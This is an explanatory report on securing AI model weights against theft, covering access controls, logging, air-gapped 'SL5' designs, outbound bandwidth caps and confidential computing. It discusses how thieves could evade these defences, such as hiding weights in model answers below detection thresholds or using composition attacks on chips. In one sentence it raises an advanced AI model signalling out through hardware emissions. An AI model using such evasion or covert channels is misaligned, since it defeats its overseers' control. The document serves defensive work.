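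Just-in-time access sets much stricter time limits, but the six-month check would still be useful. Someone has to decide who may request access, and that decision stands unless the company reviews it. An employee who moved to sales last year, for example, should no longer be able to request even brief root access to a training node.

The code also gives companies a practical reason to keep good logs. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, has five days to send the AI Office an initial report. The report should give the dates and the chain of events as far as the company knows them. A company without a reliable record of who accessed what will struggle to piece these together in five days.

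### What to record, and where to keep it

NIST's supercomputer overlay allows sparse logs from compute nodes, but privileged sessions are rare enough for a company to keep detailed logs of them. If each session starts with a request, the company knows which two hours on which machine to record in full. A useful log of the node repair would contain the following.

| Recorded item | In this repair | What an investigator can learn from it |
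|---|---|---|
| Person and account | The administrator's own name, then root | Who was acting, when several people use root |
| Approval | The colleague's name and the time of his decision | Who agreed, and whether he took ten minutes or two seconds |
| Device | The laptop's identity and network address | Whether the session came from her machine |
| Request | One node, two hours, the alert number | What she was supposed to be doing |
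| Commands | Driver diagnosis, driver replacement, restart | What she did |
| Data read | System files only, with the volume | Whether she opened weights, and how much she could have taken |

A recording of an administrator's commands may not show what those commands do. If the administrator runs a script called "check-driver", the recording may show only the script's name, even if the script reads every checkpoint. The company therefore also needs operating system records, which can list each program that starts and each file it opens. The storage system should separately count the data it sends to each account. This count is the most important record for detecting theft of weights, because the administrator of one compute node has no control over it.

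An intruder with root on a machine can erase any log stored there. Moving the log to the management zone, where Guo and Tomlinson place auditing, may not be enough, because the people who run that zone are the administrators whose actions most need to be recorded.

A safer arrangement sends every event, within seconds, to a separate system with different administrators. The cluster's machines can add entries to that system but cannot read, change or delete them. Write-once storage can also prevent that system's administrators from deleting anything before a fixed date.

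A hash chain makes tampering with the log visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The log system computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. A person who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from that point on, so the company should regularly store a copy of the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach.

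Even a perfectly protected log contains only what machines send to it. An intruder with root can stop the logging program or feed it false events. The entries from before he took over remain trustworthy, and they usually include the login and the request that let him in. The log system should raise an alarm when a machine stops sending events, since that gap may be the only sign of what he did next. Whether anyone notices such alarms in practice has to be judged from past intrusions.

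### Sixty administrators

Temporary grants reduce a company's exposure by shortening the time administrators hold privileged access. If a cluster has 60 administrators with permanent privileged access, together they hold it for 60 × 720 = 43,200 person-hours in a 30-day month (720 hours). If each instead receives five two-hour grants that month, the total is 60 × 5 × 2 = 600 person-hours, a reduction of nearly 99%.

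The numbers are invented, and a cluster with serious problems would need many more grants. They also leave out part of the benefit, because each of the 600 hours may give access to only one machine, whereas permanent access covered all of them.

The reduction matters most against a thief who can use a stolen login pass only briefly. When he copies an administrator's pass at a random moment, he always gets her full powers if her access is permanent. Under the new system she holds any powers for only 10 hours in 720, so he has about a 1.4% chance of finding them active. The real chance is somewhat higher, because administrators fall for false login pages during the same hours in which they use their powers.

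A thief who controls her laptop can wait for her next grant, which comes every six days if her five grants are spread evenly, and hijack the session as soon as she opens it. Her hardware key, the approval and the short-lived credential are then all genuine. But his access is more limited than before, because a grant to repair one empty node gives him only that node for two hours. To reach the weights, he would have to hijack one of the rare sessions that include them or file his own request and get it approved.

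Expiry also does not undo changes made during the two hours of access, such as a new account or a program that runs every night. In 2024, OpenAI automatically enforced the expected configuration of its infrastructure, usually several times a day. This can overwrite unapproved changes, but it won't remove anything that the configuration files don't describe.

It should be difficult for a thief to get a request approved, but approvers get bored. If sixty administrators each make five requests a month, that is 300 requests, or about ten a day. If one request in 3,000 is malicious, an approver who clicks "yes" every time will go ten months on average before making a mistake, and by then will be used to approving requests without reading them.

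Companies can get more careful second approvals by requiring them less often. If the service handles routine restarts automatically, approvers see only the requests that could do real damage and have time to check each one against an alert or a planned experiment. Security staff can also submit occasional false requests and see who approves them. An approver from another team is less likely to collude but may know too little about the work to judge the request. None of these measures stops a thief who controls both the requester's and the approver's laptops, since he can submit the request from one and approve it from the other.

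The granting service becomes the most attractive target in the cluster. Someone who controls it can grant themselves any permission, and someone who steals the certificate authority's signing key can do the same without the service. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without revealing its key, prevents theft of the key, but an intruder inside the service can still use the module to sign a certificate. A separate system should compare every certificate the module signs with the approved requests and raise an alarm when one has no match.

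The software behind the service needs the same protection, because a small change to the policy could remove the requirement for a second approver. In 2024, OpenAI required more than one person to approve infrastructure code before deployment and restricted who could start the automated systems that build and install it. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure, and a cryptographic signature on each change so that nobody can submit one under another person's name.

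The service also controls only the routes that pass through it. A forgotten SSH key, a cloud console or a baseboard management controller with its factory password may give access to the same machines without a request. A company has to find these routes and close them or bring them under the service before it relies on expiring permissions.

Replacing sixty accounts that have permanent privileged access with one service that grants it on request usually improves security, because a company can guard one system much more carefully than sixty laptops. The benefit is smaller if the same sixty people administer the service, because any of them, or anyone who stole one of their accounts, could change the policy, approve the resulting request and edit the record.

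## The case for cutting the cluster off from outside networks

Temporary access does not stop a thief who controls the laptops of both an administrator and the colleague who approves her requests. People who would disconnect the cluster start from this problem. They argue that if a chain of machines connects the internet to the weights, a state with enough time and money will find a flaw in each machine, and its hackers can keep trying from home at no personal risk. Without such a chain, the state has to get a person or a tampered object into the building. It may manage that too, but agents take time to recruit and the police can arrest them.

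The argument applies to models so valuable that a major state would make stealing them a top priority, and most training clusters hold no such models.

### The SL5 draft standard

The most detailed plan comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organization. The task force published version 0.1 in March as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center firms took part in the technical work. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the draft. The web edition was still version 0.1 after an update on 4 June (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and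 this standard*), and there appears to be no later version.

Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker at the top of RAND's scale, a major state running a billion-dollar operation, and a target company close to automating AI research entirely. Such a company would get more value from its model's internal research than from selling access to customers. This makes isolation more plausible than it sounds, because a model used only within the company requires much less internet access.

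Besides weights, the draft protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs an attacker could poison, and outputs an attacker could use to imitate the model. Each company decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection.

Like NIST's supercomputer overlay, the draft adapts the standard federal catalog of security controls. It is deliberately incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues began with the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, new chips and vetted staff, and left most of the rest to existing high-security standards.

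### A closed network with enclaves inside it

The SL5 Network contains everything the company uses to develop, train and internally run its protected models, and it has no connection to any outside network. It can span buildings in different cities. Every machine on it, and every desk from which someone can use it, must be inside a Red Zone, a space built to the standards US intelligence agencies set for rooms holding their most sensitive material.

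A Red Zone has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a mantrap, a small lobby whose two doors interlock so nobody can follow someone else in. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned.

The SL5 Network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights and the systems that work on them directly. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research happen there. Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network link may join two enclaves directly. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run inside, and nobody may write and run code there interactively, so new programs have to be prepared outside.

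Operations on the weights require two authorized people, at least one of them a custodian from the highest personnel level. Each company chooses which commands count. It can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but the term better describes the SL5 Network around them. Each enclave has a controlled connection to the rest of that network, because code and requests have to enter and results have to leave. Hardware limits the outgoing flow. An intruder on the wider network could still attack this connection, but would first have to get onto the network, which has no login page reachable from abroad.

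### Remote work from a secured room

Under these rules, a researcher in San Francisco can still work on a cluster in another state, but not from home. She goes to a Red Zone in the company's San Francisco office and uses a computer that is part of the closed network.

The line between the two sites passes through at least two encryptors from different manufacturers. The first encrypts the traffic, the second encrypts the result, and matching devices at the far end remove the layers in reverse order. If a foreign agency discovers a flaw in one manufacturer's product, it can remove that layer, but the other product's encryption still protects the data. The US National Security Agency calls this layering the "Rule of Two". Both devices must also pass federal testing for encryption hardware.

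The draft also requires Weight Enclave traffic to go through a hardened and alarmed conduit when it leaves a Red Zone, even if it is already encrypted. A company can build such a conduit between neighboring buildings but hardly across a continent. The plan for distant offices makes sense only if a result stops counting as enclave traffic once it reaches the wider SL5 Network, and the draft doesn't specify whether it does.

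Cutting the cluster off would also end remote administration. An administrator who used to repair compute nodes from home would have to drive to the office, unless the company kept someone there all night. But malware on her home laptop would have no session to hijack, and a stolen password would be useless to anyone who couldn't also get through the mantrap.

### Debugging a failed run

Suppose the loss in a training run, a measure of the model's errors that should fall as training proceeds, shoots up overnight. Nothing on the SL5 Network can send an automatic alert to the researcher's phone, so someone on the night shift has to walk out of the Red Zone and call her.

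She leaves her phone outside and passes through the mantrap. The charts the enclave sends out show that the trouble began at step 41,200. On an ordinary cluster she would attach a debugger to the running job and look through the numbers inside the model for the first strange one, but the ban on interactive coding rules that out here.

Instead she writes a short diagnostic program that records the size of the values in each layer. She tries it on a small, less sensitive model outside the enclave, then submits it for testing and signing. If the company treats restarting from a checkpoint as a weight operation, a custodian and a second person must approve the restart. The job runs again from step 41,000 with the diagnostic included, and a few kilobytes of results come out. They point to one layer but not to the cause, so she writes a second diagnostic and repeats the procedure. When she traces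 the fault to a batch of corrupted data, her fix needs testing and signing too.

The draft sets no time limit for any of this. A company could avoid many rounds by having diagnostic tools signed in advance for the failures its researchers see most often. The tools would have to be fairly rigid, because a signed program that carries out whatever instructions a user sends it would effectively restore interactive coding.

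The procedure makes theft much harder. In the enclave, a dishonest researcher has no debugger for reading the weights, so she would have to steal them using a program that other people test before it runs.

### Five levels of staff

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), according to how close the job comes to the weights and the systems that protect them. Applicants at all levels fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The draft gives the main differences between the levels, and a separate framework document defines each level in full.

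| Level | Who or what it covers | Obligations and checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Basic corporate access | Standard nondisclosure agreement, periodic criminal record checks, new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | More access than SenL-1 | The same kind of agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More sensitive positions | Must report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Positions just below custodian | Interviews with the applicant and references; must give notice of travel |
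| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights | Intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving the company, new screening every 13 months |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times. If a state recruits one custodian, another authorized person should still be present to see what that custodian does. Everyone else, including vendors' engineers and SenL-4 staff, needs a custodian with them continuously, and the company logs what they do.

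Every desk on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so under this rule a researcher below SenL-5 needs an escort for her whole working day. The draft doesn't specify how many people one custodian may escort at once. If the limit is two or three, a company with hundreds of researchers would need a very large number of custodians. It could promote the researchers to SenL-5 instead, but then the highest level would have far more people than the low tens that some of RAND's experts insisted on.

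### Ideas leave by the front door

Cutting the cluster off works best against theft of weights, which have to leave through a wire or on a storage device. It does less to protect research ideas, which employees can remember and repeat elsewhere. Experts at a workshop RAND held in May 2025 gave the example of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose central mechanism someone could reveal in a phone call or at a party. Researchers also need to discuss ideas with each other to use them, so a company can't confine ideas to one building as it can a set of weights.

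A stolen training method can also be worth more than a stolen model. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a better training method improves every model he trains later, provided that he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

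*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which RAND published in July 2026, defines its own five insight security levels (ISLs). The first two are close to good corporate practice, and the third adds measures such as just-in-time privileged access. The fourth and fifth also restrict employees' lives outside the office.

| | ISL4, against routine operations by leading states | ISL5, against their top-priority operations |
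|---|---|---|
| Remote work | Only from approved fixed locations | None on the protected ideas; all such work happens at approved secure sites |
| Travel | Strict rules on international trips | Wider restrictions, and possibly living quarters on site |
| Communication | No sharing through personal devices; the company reviews publications and social media | No sharing outside approved rooms and systems |
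| Separation of staff | Encryption keeps compartments apart, even from privileged users | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

The last row may do the most damage to research, since progress often comes from combining ideas from different projects. RAND recognizes this difficulty and does not recommend ISL5 to anyone in particular. Its levels describe what a company would probably need to protect a given idea from a given attacker. A company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its ideas only at the second.

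RAND's experts disagreed over whether the upper levels were worth the cost, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive. Specialists from intelligence agencies mostly considered physical measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money.

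The SL5 draft similarly applies different intelligence agency building rules depending on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also the theft of ideas and sabotage. For a company that cares mainly about weights, the closed network offers a large benefit with fewer of these personal restrictions. A company that cares mainly about ideas could pay for the network and still lose them through employees' conversations outside work.

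### What still crosses an air gap

Attackers have reached disconnected networks before. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, got into control systems that had no internet connection, probably on removable drives. In 2008 an infected flash drive carried malware into the US military's classified networks, and removing it took more than a year. RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks as one way to steal an idea.

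A training cluster is harder to seal than a uranium plant because it constantly needs new material from outside. Under the SL5 draft, all incoming data goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where automated detectors look for content designed to corrupt a model or take control of it. Data that passes can go in. People review the data that the detectors flag or cannot classify, but the company may let them check only a sample of this data. A poisoned document that the detectors miss may therefore enter without anyone reading it.

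Thiergart and colleagues admit that this is a serious weakness. They call reliable detection an unsolved research problem and say the best available defenses are not enough against sophisticated attackers. They would keep the staging area and invest in better detectors, but they acknowledge that the necessary breakthroughs may never come. Attackers could also get in through new chips and servers. To guard against this, the draft recommends checking suppliers, testing for counterfeits and physically inspecting components.

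A saboteur only has to get malware into the cluster, as Stuxnet demonstrated, but a thief also has to get the weights out. If the cluster is cut off from outside networks, his malware cannot simply send them to a server abroad. He could try to pick up electromagnetic signals from the machines, or persuade someone to carry out a drive. To block the signals, the draft requires shielded racks that weaken them by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. This requirement is also meant to counter an advanced AI model that deliberately varies its hardware's emissions to send a message.

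The second method is more worrying because the draft itself requires people to carry drives. Any transfer out of an enclave that exceeds the outgoing data limit must travel on encrypted physical media. A stolen drive is useless without its key, so the custodians who control the keys become more valuable targets than the courier. The air gap protects better against theft than against sabotage, but an attacker with people inside could still do either.

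### Training in more than one building

The rule that an enclave must fit in one building may be the hardest for AI companies to accept. When several groups of machines train one model together, each group calculates a gradient, a list of adjustments to the weights based on the data it has just processed. The groups usually combine these lists before starting the next step.

For a model with a trillion weights, a gradient stored at two bytes per number takes two terabytes. If each training step lasts ten seconds, the sites need to combine their gradients 8,640 times a day. These figures are illustrative, and engineers can compress gradients or exchange them less often. But couriers with encrypted drives might manage one exchange a day, so each site would train alone for thousands of steps between exchanges.

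Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across several sites may be infeasible under their rules. They speculatively suggest exchanging gradients by courier once a day during reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing at that stage goes into producing the attempts, so infrequent exchanges may do less harm than at other stages. Nobody has shown that this would work for a frontier model.

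The authors would consider relaxing the rule if someone could show that long-distance links are safe. They list as an open question whether any such link can withstand attack by a major state, even with several encryptors in series. The secured room in San Francisco depends on the same equipment, so the answer matters there too. Less would be at stake, because the line to the office carries code and results, while a line between enclaves might carry the weights themselves. But an intruder who broke into the office line would be on the closed network.

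### Whether a company can vet its own custodians

The whole design depends on the people at SenL-5, and Thiergart and colleagues don't claim a company can vet those people well enough. They call their five levels the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs". A company can interview references and search the sources the law lets it use, but it cannot check whether an intelligence service already has a file on the applicant. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit monitoring after hiring, and the authors have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

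They propose two-person authorization partly because it limits what one badly vetted custodian can do. They also suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a national security memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help.

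Such help might come with conditions that companies dislike. Just Security also cites a report that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected. A company that depends on researchers from abroad might prefer imperfect private vetting to a government clearance that half of its researchers could never get.

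Certifying the buildings raises a similar problem. For intelligence work, a government official certifies that a secure room meets the standard. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager does it, and the authors ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A security chief whose employer has just spent heavily on a room has an incentive to approve it.

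### Switching to SL5 within six months

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months. Companies wouldn't have to disconnect their clusters now, and could work normally until a model became dangerous or valuable enough to justify the restrictions.

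Six months is very short for such a change. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) allows six to 12 months to reach a security level two steps lower, with 262 controls meant to stop organized criminals and insiders. The Task Force's schedule is credible only if a company has already built its Red Zones, bought suitable hardware and vetted its custodians. Chips need the longest notice because manufacturers must include the security features before they finalize a design.

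Waiting could be expensive. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* in April 2025 that dozens of data center sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners could not upgrade them to the required security. But a company that prepares early risks paying for shielded rooms it never uses. SL5 is meant to be ready when companies automate AI research, but the Task Force thinks that, on the current path, it will probably arrive after that. Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centers with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a research training program.

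Isolation is closer to practical for models that have finished training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models, and argues that companies could build them today with proven technology. The design uses data diodes, which physically limit data to flowing in one direction. It also requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design would be much harder to apply to training, because a model that only answers questions can reasonably run on fixed software, while researchers change a training program all the time, as the failed run in San Francisco showed.

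The attacker in the threat model spends years on an operation, so a company that disconnects on six months' notice may have been compromised long before it decided to. If the company only unplugs its existing cluster, the attacker's altered firmware and recruited employee may remain inside. The company would need to start the closed network with hardware and software it had checked from the beginning, and to examine the weights and code it brought across.

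## The case for capping what any session can take out

People who favor capping outgoing data assume that a thief will eventually have full administrator rights, and they want the theft to be slow or useless even then. The thief could be an intruder who has been inside for years or a custodian who has changed sides, and either would already hold valid credentials.

An outbound bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave a protected part of the cluster. It relies on the size of the weights. A password or an email takes a fraction of a second to send, but a frontier model takes up terabytes, so a cap can stretch the copying from minutes to months. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that such a limit might hold even if an attacker had taken over every server behind it.

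Unlike an air gap, a cap leaves the cluster connected. An administrator can still repair a node from home, because a command-line session sends out very little data.

### How long it takes to copy a model

A file of S bytes contains 8S bits. If the cap is C bits per second and a thief can use a share f of it, he can send fC bits each second. The copying time in seconds is therefore:

T = 8S / (fC)

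A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy first that file and then a version he has compressed to four bits per parameter, if he has the whole connection to himself (f = 1).

| Outbound cap | Full file, 2 TB | Compressed file, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
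| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

Compressing a model to four bits makes it somewhat less accurate, but a thief may well accept that to cut the transfer time by three quarters. A company that bases its cap on the size of its own files will therefore set it too high. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still counts strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defenses.

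The cap has to cover everything that leaves the protected area. If the company instead limits each session to 1 Mbit/s, a thief who opens a hundred sessions can take the full file in under two days.

Slowing a copy also helps only if somebody notices it, or the model loses its value, before it finishes. A company that never examines its outgoing traffic will lose the model after 185 days instead of 27 minutes. Copying is harder during a training run because the weights change at every step and the thief needs one fixed version. If the company deletes old checkpoints, he has to hide 2 TB somewhere in the cluster for six months.

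### When a busy service needs the bandwidth

A cap can't be lower than the traffic the company needs to send. Suppose a service sends its customers 32 Mbit/s of text, which is about a million tokens (word fragments) per second at four bytes each. A thief who used all of that capacity could take the 2 TB file in just under six days, or the compressed one in a day and a half.

The thief could hardly use all the bandwidth, because every customer would stop getting answers and someone would complain. But traffic rises and falls, so the company has to set the cap above the average. If it allows 64 Mbit/s to cope with busy hours, the thief can take the spare 32 Mbit/s on an average day without delaying any answers. He still needs only six days, and the company will catch him only if it also compares the traffic with what its customers asked for.

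*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends requiring every message that leaves a server to match a request that came in, so that malware on the server cannot start sending data by itself. A thief would have to either send the requests too, which means creating a great deal of false customer traffic, or hide pieces of the weights in answers to real customers.

Hiding data in real answers is slow, because customers notice strange answers. If the thief can use 5% of the 32 Mbit/s this way, f is 0.05 and the full copy takes 116 days. A company can reduce f further by checking the answers. A language model usually chooses each token using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A separate machine with the same weights and seed can repeat the work and check whether the server sent the correct tokens.

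*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested an alarm of this kind on four models. It went off quickly in every test where the attacker ignored the seed when choosing tokens. Some attackers who accounted for the seed and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, though, the busy service above would leak 30,000 bits per second, so the full file would take about 17 years to leak.

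### Making the answers smaller

Redwood Research proposes shrinking the legitimate traffic so that the company can lower the cap. The company keeps the strong model in an inner data center and trains a weaker model, whose loss it could tolerate, to imitate it. It puts copies of the weaker model both there and in an outer data center that serves customers. When the strong model writes an answer, the inner data center sends out only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. A word that the weaker model predicted with near certainty takes almost no data to send.

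In a small experiment, researchers trained a small language model to imitate a larger one and found that correcting it took less than one bit per token, compared with 32 bits per token for plain text. At one bit per token, the service that needed 32 Mbit/s would need only 1 Mbit/s, and a thief using all of it would again need 185 days. However, the models were far weaker than today's, and the larger one always picked its most likely next word, which made its answers easier to predict. A working service would also have to send labels to match each answer with its customer.

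The post also compares a model's size with the total amount of text it will ever write. Its example is a future 100 TB model that writes a short book for every person on Earth, for a total of 800 trillion tokens. At one bit per token, the books take up 100 TB, the same as the model. At a tenth of a bit per token, which Redwood considers optimistic, they take up 10 TB, so a company could in principle set a lifetime limit on outgoing data that is smaller than the model.

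The argument is weaker for the cheaper models that most people use. Companies make these small and run them heavily, so their total output can be many times their size. Redwood admits that the ratio of output to size is the main uncertainty and that the companies have better figures than outsiders do.

The post estimates about a 25% chance that upload limits can cheaply force a thief to get past the data center's physical security. It gives about a 60% chance that serious work on the limits would produce a useful line of defense, though not one that guarantees this. Its author is not a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea, and no specialist had reviewed the post.

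### Lower caps for training clusters

A training cluster doesn't serve customers, so its cap on outgoing data can be much lower than that of a cluster that does. It mostly sends out charts, error logs and test results. A 1 Mbit/s connection carries nearly 11 GB a day, enough for a large number of charts. Redwood Research suggests training in a separate data center with stricter limits and physically carrying the finished weights to the data center that serves customers.

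Some research produces far more data. A team studying a model's internal numbers can generate terabytes in an afternoon, so it would have to analyze the data inside the cluster and send out only the conclusions. Redwood would let researchers who use the model heavily work on machines next to it, with a second cap between those machines and the outside world.

A company can also cap connections inside the cluster. The storage zone has to feed the accelerators at full speed, but neither needs a fast connection to the login nodes. A cap on those connections would slow a thief copying data through an ordinary remote session well before the data reached the edge of the cluster.

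Thiergart and colleagues make the same assumption about size in the SL5 draft. Their outbound limit on Weight Enclaves works only if the protected model is much larger than the results that must leave the enclave, and they require other controls where it isn't. To keep the results small, they suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The protected model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside the enclave could carry it out.

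The draft lists specific thresholds among its open questions. Each company is to set its own limit, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects, so that theft would take unacceptably long.

### Who can raise the cap

Administrators can already limit traffic on most network equipment with a command. This is cheap, but a thief with administrator rights can change the limit the same way. If a cap is meant to hold even after every password is stolen, it must be impossible to change with a password.

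| How the company sets the cap | Who can raise it |
|---|---|
| A rule on a router or firewall | Any network administrator, or a thief in that administrator's session |
| A setting in a rented cloud | The company's cloud administrators and some of the provider's staff |
| A separate limiting device with no remote login | Someone standing in front of it |
| A cable and connectors that cannot carry more | Someone who installs faster ones |

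The SL5 draft requires a hardware limit on outgoing data for Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues also want monitoring for unusual traffic and hidden messages, but they intend the hardware limit to hold even if the monitoring fails.

Redwood Research would add several independent meters. A splitter can divide the light in an optical fiber so that two or more devices count the same outgoing data, and the company could build them from different manufacturers' parts. A meter needs no internet connection because it can show the total on a screen that a guard reads. The company could use separate one-way cables to keep incoming data fast.

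Hardware caps have drawbacks. If the company sets one too low, someone has to visit the data center to change it, perhaps during an outage. The cap also doesn't limit connections that bypass it. A thief may be able to send the weights through a vendor's forgotten maintenance line, or through the separate network for the baseboard management controllers if that network has a fast route to the internet. Redwood proposes a building with thick walls and a single entrance for all cables, which is much easier to arrange before construction than after.

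### Anthropic's caps and NIST's one sentence

Anthropic adopted bandwidth controls in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections, alongside the approval system for access to weights. The controls limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when its volume looks suspicious. In its own report on the protections, Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures.

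The company aimed to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to finish copying a model before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems, but it did not claim to have achieved this. ASL-3 covered undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups, but not the more advanced operations of nation-states. The report does not state what the limits are or whether hardware enforces them, so outsiders can't assign a value to C in the formula.

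Anthropic reported one benefit that didn't depend on how low the limits were. To set them, its staff had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Few companies have this information in detail, and without it, a company's first cap will probably break something.

The 2025 report also described the controls as preparation for possibly moving weights to air-gapped networks. In May 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, expressed doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. But by October the company had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much they slowed its work, and it planned to run finished models in such environments soon.

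In the same update, Anthropic described a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also now cryptographically signs all the text its models pass around inside the company. The signatures had so far revealed one rare, harmless fault. The public version of the roadmap, from which Anthropic has removed sensitive details, doesn't mention bandwidth caps, so their progress since 2025 is unknown.

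The NIST draft covers caps in less detail. Guo and Tomlinson mention limiting the rate at gateways in one sentence, without giving a figure or saying who should control the setting. The same passage describes high-speed transfer nodes, so a company could follow the draft closely and still have no useful cap.

### Machines whose operators can't read them

A cap limits how fast a thief can send the weights out, but it doesn't stop him from reading them first. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by keeping data encrypted and isolated while a machine is using it, so that someone can run the machine without being able to see what is on it.

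This matters because most AI companies rent at least some of their hardware. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights can be no more secure than its compute provider. The post's accusation against Anthropic goes well beyond that principle, but the principle itself is hard to dispute while a provider's staff can read the memory of the machines they maintain.

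Attestation, a way for a machine to prove what it is and what software it is running, makes confidential computing possible at a distance. In a design that applies both to accelerators, loading a model would go roughly like this:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a separate service.

2. When a server starts, a tamper-resistant part of each accelerator checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. This part is called the hardware root of trust. It also computes a hash of the software it has loaded.

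3. The accelerator signs a report containing the hash, using a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip and that nobody can read out.

4. The key service checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the hash is on its list of approved software. If both are right, it encrypts the decryption key so that only this chip can open it.

5. The accelerator decrypts the weights inside its own protected memory. It encrypts anything sensitive again before passing it back to the rest of the server.

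An administrator with root on that server can restart it, replace it or delete its files, but she can no longer read the model's weights. If she searches the server's memory for them, she finds only encrypted data.

The thief's best targets are now the key service and the list of approved software. If he can add his own program to the list, genuine chips will decrypt the weights for it. Software approvals therefore need the same two-person rules and independent logs as the service that grants administrators temporary access.

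### OpenAI's proposal and the chips since

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed much of this in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. The proposal called for accelerators that could prove they were genuine, and weights that stayed encrypted until they reached the chip. If it were fully implemented, only accelerators belonging to authorized parties could decrypt a model. Cloud engineers and data center technicians would have no access to the weights, nor would anyone who stole their credentials or bribed them.

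The proposal was a call for research, and OpenAI described success as "far from given". The first accelerators with confidential computing were just coming onto the market, and OpenAI warned that the equivalent technology in ordinary processors had a history of vulnerabilities.

The products have improved since, but they still fall short of what the SL5 draft asks for. Thiergart and colleagues examined the state of the hardware in March 2026 and found several gaps:

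- In Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, the isolation of memory and the checking of code depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. The draft wants the accelerator to control both, so that someone who has taken over the rest of the server can't switch them off.
- Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. A technician with a probe on the circuit board is outside the threats they designed for, although he is one of the people the draft is most concerned about.
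- No current product prevents composition attacks, in which a thief combines permitted operations to do something forbidden. One approved operation might copy a block of numbers and another might send a block of results out of the chip. Each is harmless alone, but a thief who controls their order can use the two to export the weights.

The draft describes two possible remedies for the last problem. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved order. It also removes the company's need to trust the main processor. The other remedy is to merge many small operations into a few large fixed ones and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or together. A company could do this without waiting for a chip manufacturer, but its engineers would have to write more complicated software, and researchers constantly change their training code.

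Training is harder to protect because thousands of accelerators exchange data at every step, so the draft also requires encryption on the links between them. Under the draft, companies should test a sample of new accelerators before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that the server cannot read the protected memory. The draft also leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time, since these features take years to develop and companies can't add them to hardware they already own.

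Simpler faults may also undo the protection. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an accelerator's memory is not properly cleared after a job, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data.

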